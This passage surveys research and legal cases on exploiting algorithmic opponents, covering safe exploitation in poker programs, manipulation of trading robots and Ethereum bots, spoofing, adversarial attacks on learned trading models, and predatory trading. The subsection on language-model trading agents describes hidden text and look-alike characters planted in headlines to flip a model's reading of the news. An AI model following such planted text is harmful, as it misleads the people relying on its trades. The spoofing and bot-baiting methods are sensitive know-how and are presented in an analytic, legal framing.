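Here m is the model, y is whatever would hurt the rival most, and c(n) is the rival's confidence in the model after n observations. In one version, c(n) rises by 10 percentage points with each observation until it reaches 100%. After three observations, the rival has 30% confidence in the model, and where it has no observations, it prepares for y.

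With only 100 observed games, this version did at least as well as an equilibrium strategy, although the improvement was very small. It also produced useful responses from games the opponent had played against itself. A version that trusted the model fully after a single observation did not solve the problem, because it still won more against the model and less against the real opponent as confidence increased.

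Johanson and Bowling proved that if c(n) = n/(n + s), where s is a constant, the response maximises the rival's expected winnings, given the data, under the least favourable of a range of prior beliefs about the opponent. The rival therefore does not have to choose a single belief. This guarantee does not limit the rival's losses to a chosen amount. The calculation also ignores the age of the observations, so a thousand hands from last year count as much as a thousand from today, even if the opponent has changed its policy since.

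### Staking only what the opponent has given away

Ganzfried and Sandholm published a stricter approach in 2015, which Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe and extend. The rival starts with an equilibrium strategy and keeps an account, k, of how much the opponent's mistakes have already given away. After each round, it updates the account as follows:

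k<sub>t+1</sub> = k<sub>t</sub> + u(x<sub>t</sub>, y<sub>t</sub>) − v

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the rival's strategy in that round and v is the value of the game. The rival cannot see the opponent's full policy, so y<sub>t</sub> is the most damaging policy that fits the observed moves. In one version of the method, the rival plays a best response to its model only if that response's exploitability is at most k. Otherwise it plays an equilibrium strategy.

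Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that lost to the other three. An opponent who played it against the equilibrium mix would be certain to lose a point, so k would rise from 0 to 1. The rival could then risk playing paper with certainty for one round. If the opponent answered with scissors, k would fall back to 0, and the rival would return to the equilibrium mix with no overall loss.

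A rival who follows this rule can expect at least the value of the game over a whole match, whatever the opponent does. Feigning mistakes doesn't help the opponent, because the opponent loses expected value on them before the rival takes any risk. The account records expected results, so a lucky run of cards does not count as a mistake by the opponent.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, however, this method never exploits anybody. The 50-30-20 policy, like every other policy, breaks even against the equilibrium mix, so k stays at 0. A player can therefore fake a habit without expecting to lose anything to that mix, and a rival who wants to exploit the habit has to take a real risk.

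The guarantee also requires an exact equilibrium strategy, which is unavailable in large games. Jeary and Turrini adapted the method to approximate equilibrium strategies by measuring gifts against the worst result of the rival's starting strategy instead of the value of the game. If the starting strategy could lose 0.1 points per round, the adapted method guarantees only that the rival's expected loss will not exceed that amount.

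### Checking a counter-strategy before playing it

Li and Huang's program, which the section on exploitability introduced, checks the worst case of every strategy before playing it. Their main test was in Leduc hold'em, the six-card poker game that Caen and colleagues also used. The program starts with a strategy very close to equilibrium and goes through three steps at set points in the match:

1. It looks for deviations. It sorts the opponent's decisions into 12 groups by round, strength of hand and whether the opponent faces a raise, and calculates a confidence interval for how often the opponent takes each action. It acts only if the whole interval is more than 10 percentage points away from the equilibrium frequency. The intervals allow for repeated checking, so under the method's statistical assumptions, the chance of any false alarm in a match is at most 5%.
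2. It solves for a hedged response. The model assumes the smallest deviation consistent with the interval, and equilibrium play wherever the program has found nothing. The program then calculates a response at one of seven levels of confidence between 0 and 0.9.
3. It calculates an exact best response to its own new strategy. If that could win more than a set budget, usually 0.15 chips per hand, the program discards the strategy and keeps or returns to a safer one. Otherwise it may try up to two higher levels of confidence.

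In Leduc, the check takes about 3 milliseconds, while finding the response takes 6.6 seconds. The check does not use the opponent model, so a mistake in the model can reduce the program's winnings but cannot raise its expected loss above the budget. However, the budget applies to each hand, so an opponent who knew the program's strategy could keep winning up to 0.15 chips per hand for the whole match, which Ganzfried and Sandholm's method would not allow.

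Li and Huang first tested hedged responses with a perfect model of the opponent. Against one who called far too often, a response with a confidence of 0.5 earned 46% of what the best response did and was only 6% as exploitable. That opponent was a favourable case, and there was almost nothing to gain from a milder one within the budget. The best response to the mildest opponent was the riskiest strategy in the comparison, with an exploitability of 3.01 chips per hand. When an opponent is close to equilibrium, many replies earn nearly the same amount, and a best response commits fully to whichever earns slightly more.

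The program then had to learn about 24 opponents by playing 800 hands against each. The table shows the average gain over an equilibrium strategy, in the last fifth of those hands, for the program and for other methods. The last column shows how exploitable each method's riskiest strategy was.

| Method | Gain, chips per hand | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 6.11 |
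| Coin toss between best response and equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Hedged response, confidence fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's program | 0.209 | 0.150 |

Hedging accounted for almost all of the improvement in safety over the coin toss, and adjusting the confidence during the match added little. However, a fixed confidence of 0.5 was not guaranteed in advance to stay within the budget, and in another test a confidence of 0.7 exceeded it by 65%.

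#### An opponent who feigns a habit

Li and Huang also tested an opponent that pretended to have a strong bias, then switched to the best response to the program's new strategy once the program had adapted. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand over the match. Without the budget, the same program relied fully on its model and lost an average of 1.25 chips per hand, and up to 3.24 in a single hand.

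*SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026) also deals with opponents who change their play. It combines a limit on risk with an estimate of whether a better opportunity will come later. It earned 65% as much from weak opponents as a program that simply played the best response to its model of the opponent, and its worst loss was about one-fifteenth as large. It took about nine hands to recover after an opponent changed its play.

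#### When the evidence comes too slowly

The budget protected Li and Huang's program, but the program often found nothing it could safely exploit. Half of its 24 opponents deviated slightly in many situations instead of making one or two obvious blunders. In a separate test against these 12, it found a usable deviation in only one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. Confirming that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10% requires roughly 1,000 observations, but 800 hands provided only 40 to 155 per group of decisions.

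Even a large mistake can be hard to confirm if it is rare. In a ten-card version of Leduc hold'em, Li and Huang tested a program against three opponents that blundered in a situation that seldom came up. A best response would have won at least 1.30 chips per hand from each, but after 800 hands the program had gained nothing.

Hidden cards add to the delay. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) estimates how much of an opponent's safely exploitable weakness a rival can confirm if it sees the opponent's cards only when neither player folds. In the test game, a rival could confirm about three-quarters of this weakness in a typical opponent from the betting alone, and about 90% when it also saw the cards revealed at the end of hands. But the researchers also constructed an opponent for which a rival could confirm none of this weakness from the betting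 alone.

### Programs that learn to exploit

A program can learn in advance how to adapt to different kinds of opponent, rather than solving for a new response during a match. StratFormer, the poker program by Caen and colleagues, trained on 50 artificial opponents. When an opponent could lose at least 0.40 big blinds per hand, the program learned to imitate the best response. For less exploitable opponents, up to 35% of the training signal came from an equilibrium strategy.

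This made the program cautious on average but put no limit on its losses. Its worst result was against a player who called slightly too often, where it did 0.171 big blinds per hand worse than an equilibrium strategy. Caen and colleagues suggest that it bluffed too much against somebody who rarely folded. If so, the program had enough information about the opponent's habit but chose the wrong response.

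In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a program by reinforcement learning against past versions of itself and a set of weak opponents. Unlike StratFormer, which relies heavily on running counts, the program reads a complete record of earlier hands. In Leduc, it won 1.10 big blinds per hand from the weak opponents it had trained against and 1.16 from 12 new ones. When the researchers hid the earlier hands, its winnings fell to 0.54 and 0.52. About half of its winnings therefore came from what it had learned about its opponent during the match.

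StratFormer's average gain of 0.11 can't be compared directly with AlphaExploitem's larger figures, because it measures improvement over an equilibrium strategy, while AlphaExploitem's figures are total winnings. AlphaExploitem's opponents were also often much weaker. One raised 95% of the time, and another almost always folded when it could.

Both teams tested safety by playing their programs against an equilibrium strategy. StratFormer did 0.05 big blinds per hand worse than the equilibrium strategy did against itself, and AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even. These tests provide little evidence about the worst case, because an equilibrium strategy is not designed to exploit its opponent. It would have been better to train a second program to beat each one, or to calculate the best response to how each one plays after a misleading series of hands.

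Nearly all the test opponents also kept the same policy throughout. The exception was one of AlphaExploitem's opponents, which alternated between two extreme styles every 50 hands of Kuhn poker, a three-card game. Neither team tested an opponent that faked a habit to exploit the program's response.

### Games too large to solve

Methods that solve for a hedged response need to cover the whole game or a simplified version of it. Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2014), in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, made restricted Nash responses faster to compute by sampling parts of the game, and applied the method to limit hold'em. In a larger game, a program responding to a new opponent during play can only look a few moves ahead and estimate what would happen after that.

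Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, took this approach. Their program uses the model of the opponent for the moves it looks at and assumes that both sides play an equilibrium afterwards. In full no-limit hold'em, an unhedged version won significantly more from Slumbot than approximate best response, the method that Timbers and colleagues used against AlphaZero. Milec and colleagues found hedging harder, because simply combining restricted Nash response with limited look-ahead breaks its guarantee. Keeping earlier parts of the game in the calculation restores the guarantee but becomes impractical in long games.

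A program that makes the equilibrium assumption also misses any mistake the opponent will make later. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) illustrates this with a game of Battleships on a two-by-two board, where each player hides a one-square ship. The opponent always fires at the top-left square last, so the program can win every game by hiding its ship there. But the earlier method did no better than an equilibrium strategy when it looked only one or two of the opponent's moves ahead.

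The new method considers a few ways the opponent's rival might play the rest of the game and uses the model to predict how the opponent would do against each. It found the hiding place no matter how few moves it looked ahead. It also succeeded on a five-by-five board, where the game can unfold in more than 10<sup>50</sup> ways. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents in Leduc, where there was no single late mistake to find, it won only about 2% more than the old method.

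These experiments assumed that the rival already had a model of the opponent. The test on the large board used full confidence in that model, so it provides no evidence about hedging in large games. The researchers varied the confidence in Leduc, but the list there contained only two styles of play, and the program could not find an unexploitable strategy even at zero confidence.

Experiments on small poker games therefore don't test some of the hardest problems. Li and Huang's guarantee depends on an exact best response to the program's own strategy, which nobody can calculate in no-limit hold'em, and a failed attack like Lisý and Bowling's can't replace that calculation. Larger games also have far more situations in which an opponent might err, so evidence about each one accumulates more slowly. Grouping situations speeds this up, but it can hide mistakes that the opponent makes in only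 some of the situations in a group.

The artificial opponents in these experiments may also be easier to exploit than serious competitors. In the bluffing game Liar's Dice, Li and Huang tested their program against 12 opponents from training runs of different lengths. A best response could have won between 0.03 and 0.48 points per game, but the program's gain averaged 0.0065.

Most developers of superhuman game programs have chosen not to exploit particular opponents. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) explains this choice for Obscuro, a program for a version of chess in which players cannot see the whole board. Obscuro aims for equilibrium play and doesn't model its opponent. In one position, it chose a gamble that wins at least half the time against anyone, even though a patient endgame would probably have been better against a weak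 player.

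## Luring a trading algorithm into bad trades

A rival can profit from a trading algorithm by prompting a response and then trading against that response. This can take far less preparation than beating a game-playing program. In the best-known case, two men identified one predictable behavior of a market maker's program just by trading with it, without having a copy of the program or training another program to attack it.

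### The Timber Hill robot

Timber Hill, a unit of the US firm Interactive Brokers, ran an automated market maker on the Oslo stock exchange. In late 2007 and early 2008, the day traders Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, who did not know each other, each noticed that it priced some rarely traded shares oddly. According to the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment in the case (Norges Høyesterett, *HR-2012-00919-A*, 2012), the robot moved its bid and ask after every trade, regardless of how many shares had changed hands or whether the trade had used up its whole offer.

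Programmers had written this policy by hand, and the men knew only how it reacted to trades. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper, according to Information Age.

Both men used the same three-stage method:

1. The trader bought a fairly large number of shares at the robot's normal asking price. The robot then raised its bid and ask.
2. He bought a few more shares at the higher price. The robot withdrew the rest of that offer and raised its prices again. He repeated this until the robot's bid was well above what he had paid in the first stage.
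3. He sold the shares back to the robot at its new bid, in several batches if necessary, while its prices came back down.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The robot offers to buy or sell up to 1,000 shares at a time, and it moves both prices by 1 krone after each trade.

| Trade | Robot's bid afterwards | Robot's ask afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 99 | 100 |
| Trader buys 1,000 at 100 | 100 | 101 |
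| Trader buys 10 at 101 | 101 | 102 |
| Trader buys 10 at 102 | 102 | 103 |
| Trader buys 10 at 103 | 103 | 104 |
| Trader buys 10 at 104 | 104 | 105 |
| Trader sells 1,000 at 104 | 103 | 104 |
| Trader sells 40 at 103 | 102 | 103 |

The trader pays 104,100 kroner and gets back 108,120, for a profit of 4,020 before commission. Almost all of the profit comes from the first 1,000 shares. The trader buys the other 40 only to push up the price at which the robot buys back the 1,000. If the robot had moved its prices in proportion to the size of each trade, buying 10 shares would have raised them by 0.01 kroner, and the trader would have lost 39 kroner on the same sequence.

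The method also worked in reverse, starting with a large sale and pushing the price down. It depended on few others trading these shares. The men usually had to finish within minutes, before someone else's order broke the pattern, and they sometimes lost money.

Prosecutors charged Veiby with 42 instances of price manipulation and Larsen with 30. Veiby made a gross profit of 243,000 kroner and Larsen made 156,442, together worth about $75,000 at the time. They averaged roughly 5,500 kroner per instance. Finextra's *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices* reports more than 2,200 transactions.

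#### From conviction to acquittal

The pattern set off automatic alarms at the exchange. On 14 March 2008, the price of Odfjell B shares swung so much that the exchange halted trading in them. Larsen later told the Financial Times, in an article AmCham Norway republished as *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, that the trouble began when he was "bored in Florida" and placed some larger trades while his family slept.

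In October 2010, an Oslo court convicted both men of market manipulation. It gave suspended sentences of 120 days to Veiby and 90 days to Larsen, and ordered them to hand over a combined 270,000 kroner. *Robotsaken*, a talk to investment firms (Falkenberg Kjøde, 2010), quotes the court's reasoning. The men were charged with misleading the market as a whole through their trades with Timber Hill, not with misleading Timber Hill itself. The court also feared that such trading would spread if allowed, and that the resulting price swings would undermine confidence in the market.

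An appeal court acquitted the men a year later. The prosecution appealed to the Supreme Court, which dismissed the appeal by three votes to two on 2 May 2012.

The men were acquitted even though all five judges agreed that the trades fitted the statute's definition of manipulation. The purchases in the second stage suggested an interest in the shares that the men did not have, and the resulting prices were artificial. It made no difference that the trades were real or that the artificial prices lasted only minutes. The EU's Court of Justice had already ruled, in a case about a price that someone had held down for one second, that an artificial price need not last for any minimum time.

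However, Judge Webster, writing for the majority, thought the definition was too broad to apply literally, because it could also cover an investor who splits a large purchase into small orders to hide how much they want to buy, as execution algorithms do every day. Norwegian law therefore allows courts to acquit when conduct fits the wording of an offence but is not the kind of wrongdoing the legislature meant to punish.

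Webster acknowledged that the men had deliberately moved the price and had no respectable purpose for doing so. But several considerations favoured them:

- Expert witnesses and other market participants regarded such trading as generally accepted.
- The men had traded openly and given no false information.
- They were small traders, and their purchases were unlikely to mislead others because they usually left part of the robot's offer untouched. Buying all of it would have been a stronger sign that the price was too low.
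- Timber Hill had since stopped adjusting its prices in this way, so the men had helped to remove an inefficiency from the market.

She also reasoned that a firm may reasonably choose a cheap program with a known weakness if fixing it would cost more than rivals are likely to win. She was reluctant to use criminal law to stop other investors from adapting to such a program, but she reached her conclusion with some doubt ("under tvil").

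Judge Tønder, for the minority, rejected the comparison with outwitting a bad trader. A person who traded like the robot would soon notice the losses and stop, but the robot could not correct itself, so the men could continue for months, creating artificial prices each time. He thought they should have reported the flaw to the financial regulator. He also noted that the head of derivatives at DnB NOR, a Norwegian bank, had contacted the exchange several times, and that price swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's products.

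The judgment therefore doesn't establish that people may manipulate a market whenever the other side is a robot. Knudsen (2012), the state prosecutor in the case, emphasised in the talk *Robotsaken* that the outcome depended on the specific facts and that new EU rules were on the way. Larsen kept trading against algorithms. He told the Financial Times that the bank UBS had recently forgotten to set a minimum price on one of its programs, which sold him some shares cheaply. The bank asked him to reverse the trade and he refused.

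### Spoofing

Larsen and Veiby had to buy shares to make the robot respond. A spoofer tries to get the same effect more cheaply by placing orders and cancelling them before anyone can fill them. Other traders see the orders in the book and misjudge supply or demand.

The spoofer doesn't need to know any particular firm's policy. The AFM found that many algorithms use order book imbalance, so a large enough buy order is likely to make some of them predict a price rise.

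Michael Coscia, an American futures trader, used two programs to lure trading algorithms into bad trades in 2011. To sell contracts, a program placed a small sell order slightly above the market and then much larger buy orders. These made demand look strong, so other traders raised their bids and bought his contracts. The program immediately cancelled the large orders and did the same in reverse to buy contracts back at a lower price. A full cycle took less than a second, and Coscia made about $1.4 million in ten weeks.

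A jury convicted Michael Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The US statute defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the order is executed. Coscia argued on appeal that the ban was too vague, since legitimate traders also cancel large numbers of orders. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the convictions, distinguishing spoofing from legitimate cancellation by the trader's intention when placing the order. Ordinary traders want their orders to trade and cancel them if circumstances change, but Coscia never wanted his large orders to trade.

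The design of Coscia's programs was strong evidence of this. They cancelled the large orders when a fraction of a second had passed, when anybody traded with part of one, or when the small order had gone through. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy", which he took to mean provoking a reaction from other algorithms. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of Coscia's small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones.

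This is also the main legal difference from the Timber Hill case. Larsen and Veiby wanted their orders to be filled, and they paid for every share they used to move the price. Such orders fall outside the US definition of spoofing, even if the buyer only wants to make a robot raise its bid. They may still count as manipulation under a broader law, as all five Norwegian judges thought. Because courts in different countries heard the two cases under different statutes, the cases don't establish a general rule that a trader may move prices with real trades.

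#### Simulated traders who read the order book

The effect of spoofing is hard to measure in a real market because nobody knows what prices would have been without it. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (2017), Wang and Wellman compared prices with and without spoofing in a simulated market. Some of their traders ignored the order book. Others followed a rule called heuristic belief learning. They used recent orders to estimate the chance that an offer at each price would be accepted, then made the offer with the highest expected profit.

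Suppose a share is worth 105 to a buyer, who estimates that a bid of 101 has a 70% chance of succeeding and a bid of 102 has an 80% chance. The expected profits are 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 and 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so the buyer bids 101. A spoofer then adds large buy orders just below the best bid. These go unfilled, making it seem that buyers must offer more. If the buyer lowers its estimates to 40% for 101 and 70% for 102, the expected profits become 1.6 and 2.1, and the buyer bids 102.

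The spoofer bids slightly below the best bid, so sellers trade with other buyers first and the spoofer is unlikely to end up with unwanted shares. Wang and Wellman found that this simple strategy raised prices and reduced traders' combined gains.

Here the researchers wrote the traders' learning rule by hand, and only its estimates came from market data. The spoofer knew that some traders learned from the order book but did not need to know their current estimates. Traders can defend themselves by ignoring the order book, but they then lose useful information. Without a spoofer, the traders who learned from the book made prices more accurate and increased the gains from trade. When Wang and Wellman let traders choose their strategies again with the spoofer present, some still found it worthwhile to learn from the book.

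### Attacks on learned trading programs

The policies in the previous examples were simple enough for a person to predict. A neural network with hundreds of inputs is harder to understand, but a computer can search for inputs that mislead it. Researchers have tried this on several kinds of trading program, making very different assumptions about what an attacker can do.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues attacked models that predict price movements from recent order book data. The attacker adds orders to the book to change the prediction while keeping the cost of those orders low. An attacker with the model's weights can calculate which orders to add for the greatest effect. The researchers also looked for a single pattern of orders that would work in many market conditions, since an attacker could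 plan this without knowing exactly what the order book will look like.

A real trader could add such orders, but the experiments used historical data. In a live market, other traders might respond to the extra orders, or trade with them, before the attack had its intended effect. A wrong prediction may not produce a bad trade, because other rules may limit how the program uses it. An attacker who intended to cancel the orders would be spoofing.

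*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies* (Faghan, Piazza and colleagues, 2020) went further by attacking policies that choose trades directly. The targets were agents trained with DQN, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each available action. Small changes to the market data the agents received made them trade worse. But a rival who can alter another firm's data has already broken into its systems or its data supplier's, and could probably do more damage in other ways. The results are therefore better evidence that the policies are fragile than that an ordinary trader could exploit them.

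An attack that only requires trading in the same market is a more serious threat. Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023) tested one in *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*. Their attacker was a neural network trained in a simulated market to place orders that would hurt its target. It did not see the target's weights or tamper with the target's data. On average across three simulated markets, it reduced the profits of a basic reinforcement learning agent by 139%, turning them into a loss. The reductions were 94% for a combination of several agents and 86% for trading software from an industrial partner.

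Of the three studies, this one comes closest to testing a commercial policy because it used the industrial partner's software. But it took place in a simulator, where an attacker can practise against the same target repeatedly at no cost. A rival in a real market would have to pay for each attempt and compete with other traders for any profit. Even if the attack made the target lose money, a third trader might gain instead of the attacker.

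#### Trading agents built on language models

Trading systems that use large language models can also read text such as news, so a rival has another way to influence them. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (2026) considers an attacker who has no access to the trading system but can alter headlines about a company on a single day. One method replaces letters in the company's name with near-identical characters from other alphabets, so that the model fails to connect the story with the right share. The other adds text that the model processes but human readers can't see, which makes good news seem bad or vice versa.

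The researchers tested this on a system that combined a learned price forecast with a language model's judgement of whether the news was good or bad. They tried nine language models on 14 months of real market data. A single day of manipulated headlines lowered the system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points.

This attacker needs to know only that the policy trades on headlines from a particular source, but must also be able to change what that source publishes. The largest loss is not typical, and the test measured the owner's losses rather than what an attacker could earn by trading on the other side.

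*TradeTrap* (2025) tested agents in which a language model makes more of the trading decisions itself. While the agents traded on historical US share prices, it interfered with different parts of their systems, including their market information and their records of their holdings. A small disturbance in one part could spread through the system and lead an agent to put far too much money into a few positions and lose heavily. However, an outside rival could not normally edit an agent's records of its own holdings.

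### Baiting bots on Ethereum

In cryptocurrency markets, people have lured trading programs into losing millions of dollars. The largest case described here took place on Ethereum, a public ledger that records cryptocurrency transactions in blocks. Many transactions are visible while they wait for a place in a block, and bots scan them for large purchases. When a bot finds one, it buys the same token first, waits for the large purchase to push up the price, and then sells. Traders call this a sandwich, and it is one way of trading ahead of a known order, which the next section covers.

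A bot like this is easy to bait because anybody can place a purchase that looks worth sandwiching. In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno did so with at least eight transactions. According to the indictment, quoted in Blockworks' *DOJ charges 2 brothers tied to $25M attack on MEV bots last year*, they knew that these would attract the bots they were targeting. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order.) The brothers did not need the bots' code. Nothing in the case suggests that the bots had learned their policy from data, and basic sandwiching is simple enough to program by hand.

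Knowing how the bots behaved was not enough to take their money. Each bot submitted its purchase, the bait and its own sale as a bundle that was supposed to go through in that order or not at all, so if the brothers had simply withdrawn the bait, the bot would have bought nothing.

#### The software flaw

To split up the bundles, the brothers exploited MEV-Boost, software that most Ethereum validators used. A validator is a participant that checks transactions and, when its turn comes, proposes the next block. With MEV-Boost, a specialised firm assembles the block, and an intermediary called a relay keeps the block's contents secret until the validator has signed its header, a short summary of the block. This secrecy is meant to stop the validator from rearranging the transactions for its own benefit.

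The brothers ran their own validators. Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, explains that their validator signed a header in which two important fields were set to zero. The relay didn't check those fields and released the block's contents. The brothers could then leave the bots' purchases in place but replace the rest of the sequence with their own transactions, so the bots were left with tokens they could not sell for anything near what they had paid. In one example from the trial, a bot exchanged $2.3 million in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, for tokens worth $8.25. The brothers took about $25 million in roughly 12 seconds.

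The bait determined which tokens the bots would buy, and the flaw removed the protection that normally made such purchases safe. Without the flaw, knowing the bots' policy would have earned the brothers little or nothing from these bundles, so the $25 million doesn't measure what that knowledge was worth. Shortly after the attack, the team behind MEV-Boost released an update that fixed the flaw, according to Axios' *DOJ busts two brothers for complex $25M Ethereum exploit* (2024).

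#### The acquittal in November 2026

Federal prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. The first trial ended in November 2025 without a verdict. The jurors had deliberated for three days after a three-week trial that Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) calls highly technical. Prosecutors asked for a new trial to begin as early as February 2026. Instead, on 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers and directed the court to close the case.

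Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, which is roughly a false statement capable of influencing the person who receives it. Clarke found that the false header fields were not material because the relay had never examined them. In her words, they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". The money laundering charge also failed because it depended on the fraud.

She also found no misrepresentation in the brothers' transactions themselves. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports her noting that they "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". Coscia, by contrast, traded on regulated futures exchanges, where a statute specifically banned what he did. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) adds that Clarke compared the case with that of Avraham Eisenberg, whose convictions over a 2022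 exploit of the cryptocurrency platform Mango Markets had been overturned for similar reasons.

Clarke said she was not deciding whether the brothers' conduct was right, or whether it broke a law that prosecutors had not used. She ruled only that the evidence could not support these charges. Her ruling does not settle how a court would treat the same bait on a regulated exchange, or a false message that the relay did read and rely on.

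#### A trap built for one bot

In a later attack, on 20 June 2026, somebody took about $7.5 million from JaredFromSubway, one of the most active sandwich bots on Ethereum. This attack didn't need a flaw in software that the whole market used. *The Predator Becomes the Prey* (2026), an analysis by the security company Blockaid, describes a fake market designed to look like the kind of opportunity the bot searched for.

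The attacker spent several weeks setting up the trap. It used 66 counterfeit tokens that imitated well-known currencies, along with fake pools in which to trade them, according to The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot*. To make a trade, the bot had to give the attacker's programs permission to spend some of its real money. In small early trades, the programs used up each permission during the trade, as the bot's owner would have expected. Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot* adds that the attacker let the bot have some small wins. The attacker then offered larger trades designed to leave the permissions open, and used those permissions to empty the bot's account.

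The small trades let the attacker check how the bot responded before risking the main attack, much as Larsen had done with Timber Hill's robot. The attacker still relied on a mistake in the bot's system, which left permissions open after the trades that needed them. But that mistake was part of how the bot traded, so the attacker could trigger it by offering what looked like an easy profit. A forum post on baiting these bots, *MEV Is a Trap and the Smartest Bots Are the Prey*, compares the technique to tricking a person into clicking a phishing link.

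## Trading ahead of an algorithm whose plans are known

A sandwich bot on Ethereum trades ahead of a purchase that someone else has already decided to make, so it doesn't have to provoke anyone into trading. A rival can trade ahead of an execution algorithm in the same way if it knows or can guess what the algorithm is about to trade.

Suppose buying 10,000 shares raises the price by 1 cent and selling 10,000 lowers it by 1 cent. A fund wants to buy 100,000 shares. On its own, it would push the price up by 10 cents and pay an average of 5 cents a share above the starting price, or $5,000 extra in total. But a rival knows about the order and buys 20,000 shares first. The table shows prices in cents above the starting price.

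| Trade | Price before | Price after | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival buys 20,000 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fund buys 100,000 | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| Rival sells 20,000 | 12 | 10 | 11 |

The fund now pays 2 cents more per share, which costs it $2,000. The rival makes 10 cents on each of its 20,000 shares, which is also $2,000. In general, if each share traded moves the price by λ, a rival who buys q shares ahead of a fund's order for Q shares gains λqQ, and the fund loses the same amount.

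A rival who notices the order only after the fund has bought half of its shares can make just $1,000, because only 50,000 shares are left to push up the price. If the rival is mistaken and no order follows, its purchase and sale roughly cancel out, but it loses the spread and risks a fall in the price before it sells. When the order is real, part of the price rise tends to fade once the fund has finished buying, so the rival can't wait long before selling.

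### Predatory trading

The same calculation applies to a trader who has to sell, such as a hedge fund whose lenders want their money back. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) models a market with a few large traders, each of whom can hold only a limited number of shares, and many long-term investors, who buy more only if the price falls. One large trader runs into difficulty and must sell everything, and the others know it.

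In their numerical example, two large traders hold 8 shares each, and one is forced to sell. The price is 116, and each share sold lowers it by 1. If the forced seller sold alone, it would push the price down to 108 and receive 112 per share on average. But the other trader sells its 8 shares at the same time, so the price falls to 100 and both receive an average of 108. The second trader then buys its shares back for 104 on average and makes a profit of 32, equal to the forced seller's loss. If it could finish selling before the forced seller started, the profit and the loss would both double to 64.

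The predator profits from the forced seller's effect on the price, whereas in the Timber Hill case Larsen and Veiby had to push up the robot's prices themselves.

More predators make the attack less severe, because each wants to buy back before the others do. In a second example, a third of the large traders are in difficulty, and Brunnermeier and Pedersen vary the number of large traders but keep their combined holdings fixed. Their formulas imply that the price falls 3.3 below its final level with two predators, but less than 0.3 below with 18. A trader whose plans have leaked to one rival may therefore be better off if everyone else learns them too. But even with very many predators, the forced seller receives less than it would from selling in secret.

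Much of their evidence for predatory trading is anecdotal. After the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management got into trouble in 1998, *Business Week* reported that Goldman Sachs and other firms had sold the same assets, driving prices down faster. Goldman admitted selling but said it had acted honourably and had no confidential information.

Index funds provide better evidence because their policy is public. A fund that tracks the S&P index has to buy any share that joins it, and from 1989 the index's publisher announced changes a week in advance. A 1997 study by Lynch and Mendenhall, which Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite, found that a share's price jumped on the day its addition was announced, kept rising until the share joined, and then partly fell back. This fits the model, in which traders buy ahead of the funds and sell to them later. But heavy trading on the day before a share joined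 suggests that many funds bought early, and some of the later fall could have happened without predators, because the funds had stopped buying.

### Back-running

An execution algorithm normally keeps its order secret, so a rival has to detect the order during execution. *Back-Running* (Yang and Zhu, 2020) models an investor who has private information about a share's true value and splits an order over two periods. After the first period, a back-runner gets a rough estimate of how much the investor bought. It infers that the share is probably worth more than its current price and buys alongside the investor in the second period. The extra buying brings the price closer to the true value, which reduces the investor's profit.

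The investor can respond by making its first order less informative. Suppose it normally buys 1,000 shares for every dollar it believes the share is underpriced. A back-runner who sees a purchase of 3,000 shares can work out that the share is $3 too cheap. If the investor instead tosses a coin and buys either 2,000 more or 2,000 fewer shares than it normally would, the same purchase could mean that the share is $1 or $5 too cheap. The drawback is that the investor no longer buys the amount it would otherwise have preferred.

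Yang and Zhu show that investors should randomise whenever back-runners' estimates are accurate enough. With ten back-runners, randomising is worthwhile even when the typical error in their estimates is about as large as the amount of uninformed trading in the market.

When there are enough back-runners, a more accurate estimate reduces their profits because the investor responds by randomising more. This result comes from a model with only two periods, because Yang and Zhu could not solve a more realistic one. Some evidence from practice supports the basic idea. They cite a 2018 study by Sağlam, which found that orders cost more to carry out when brokers split them into regular sizes at regular intervals.

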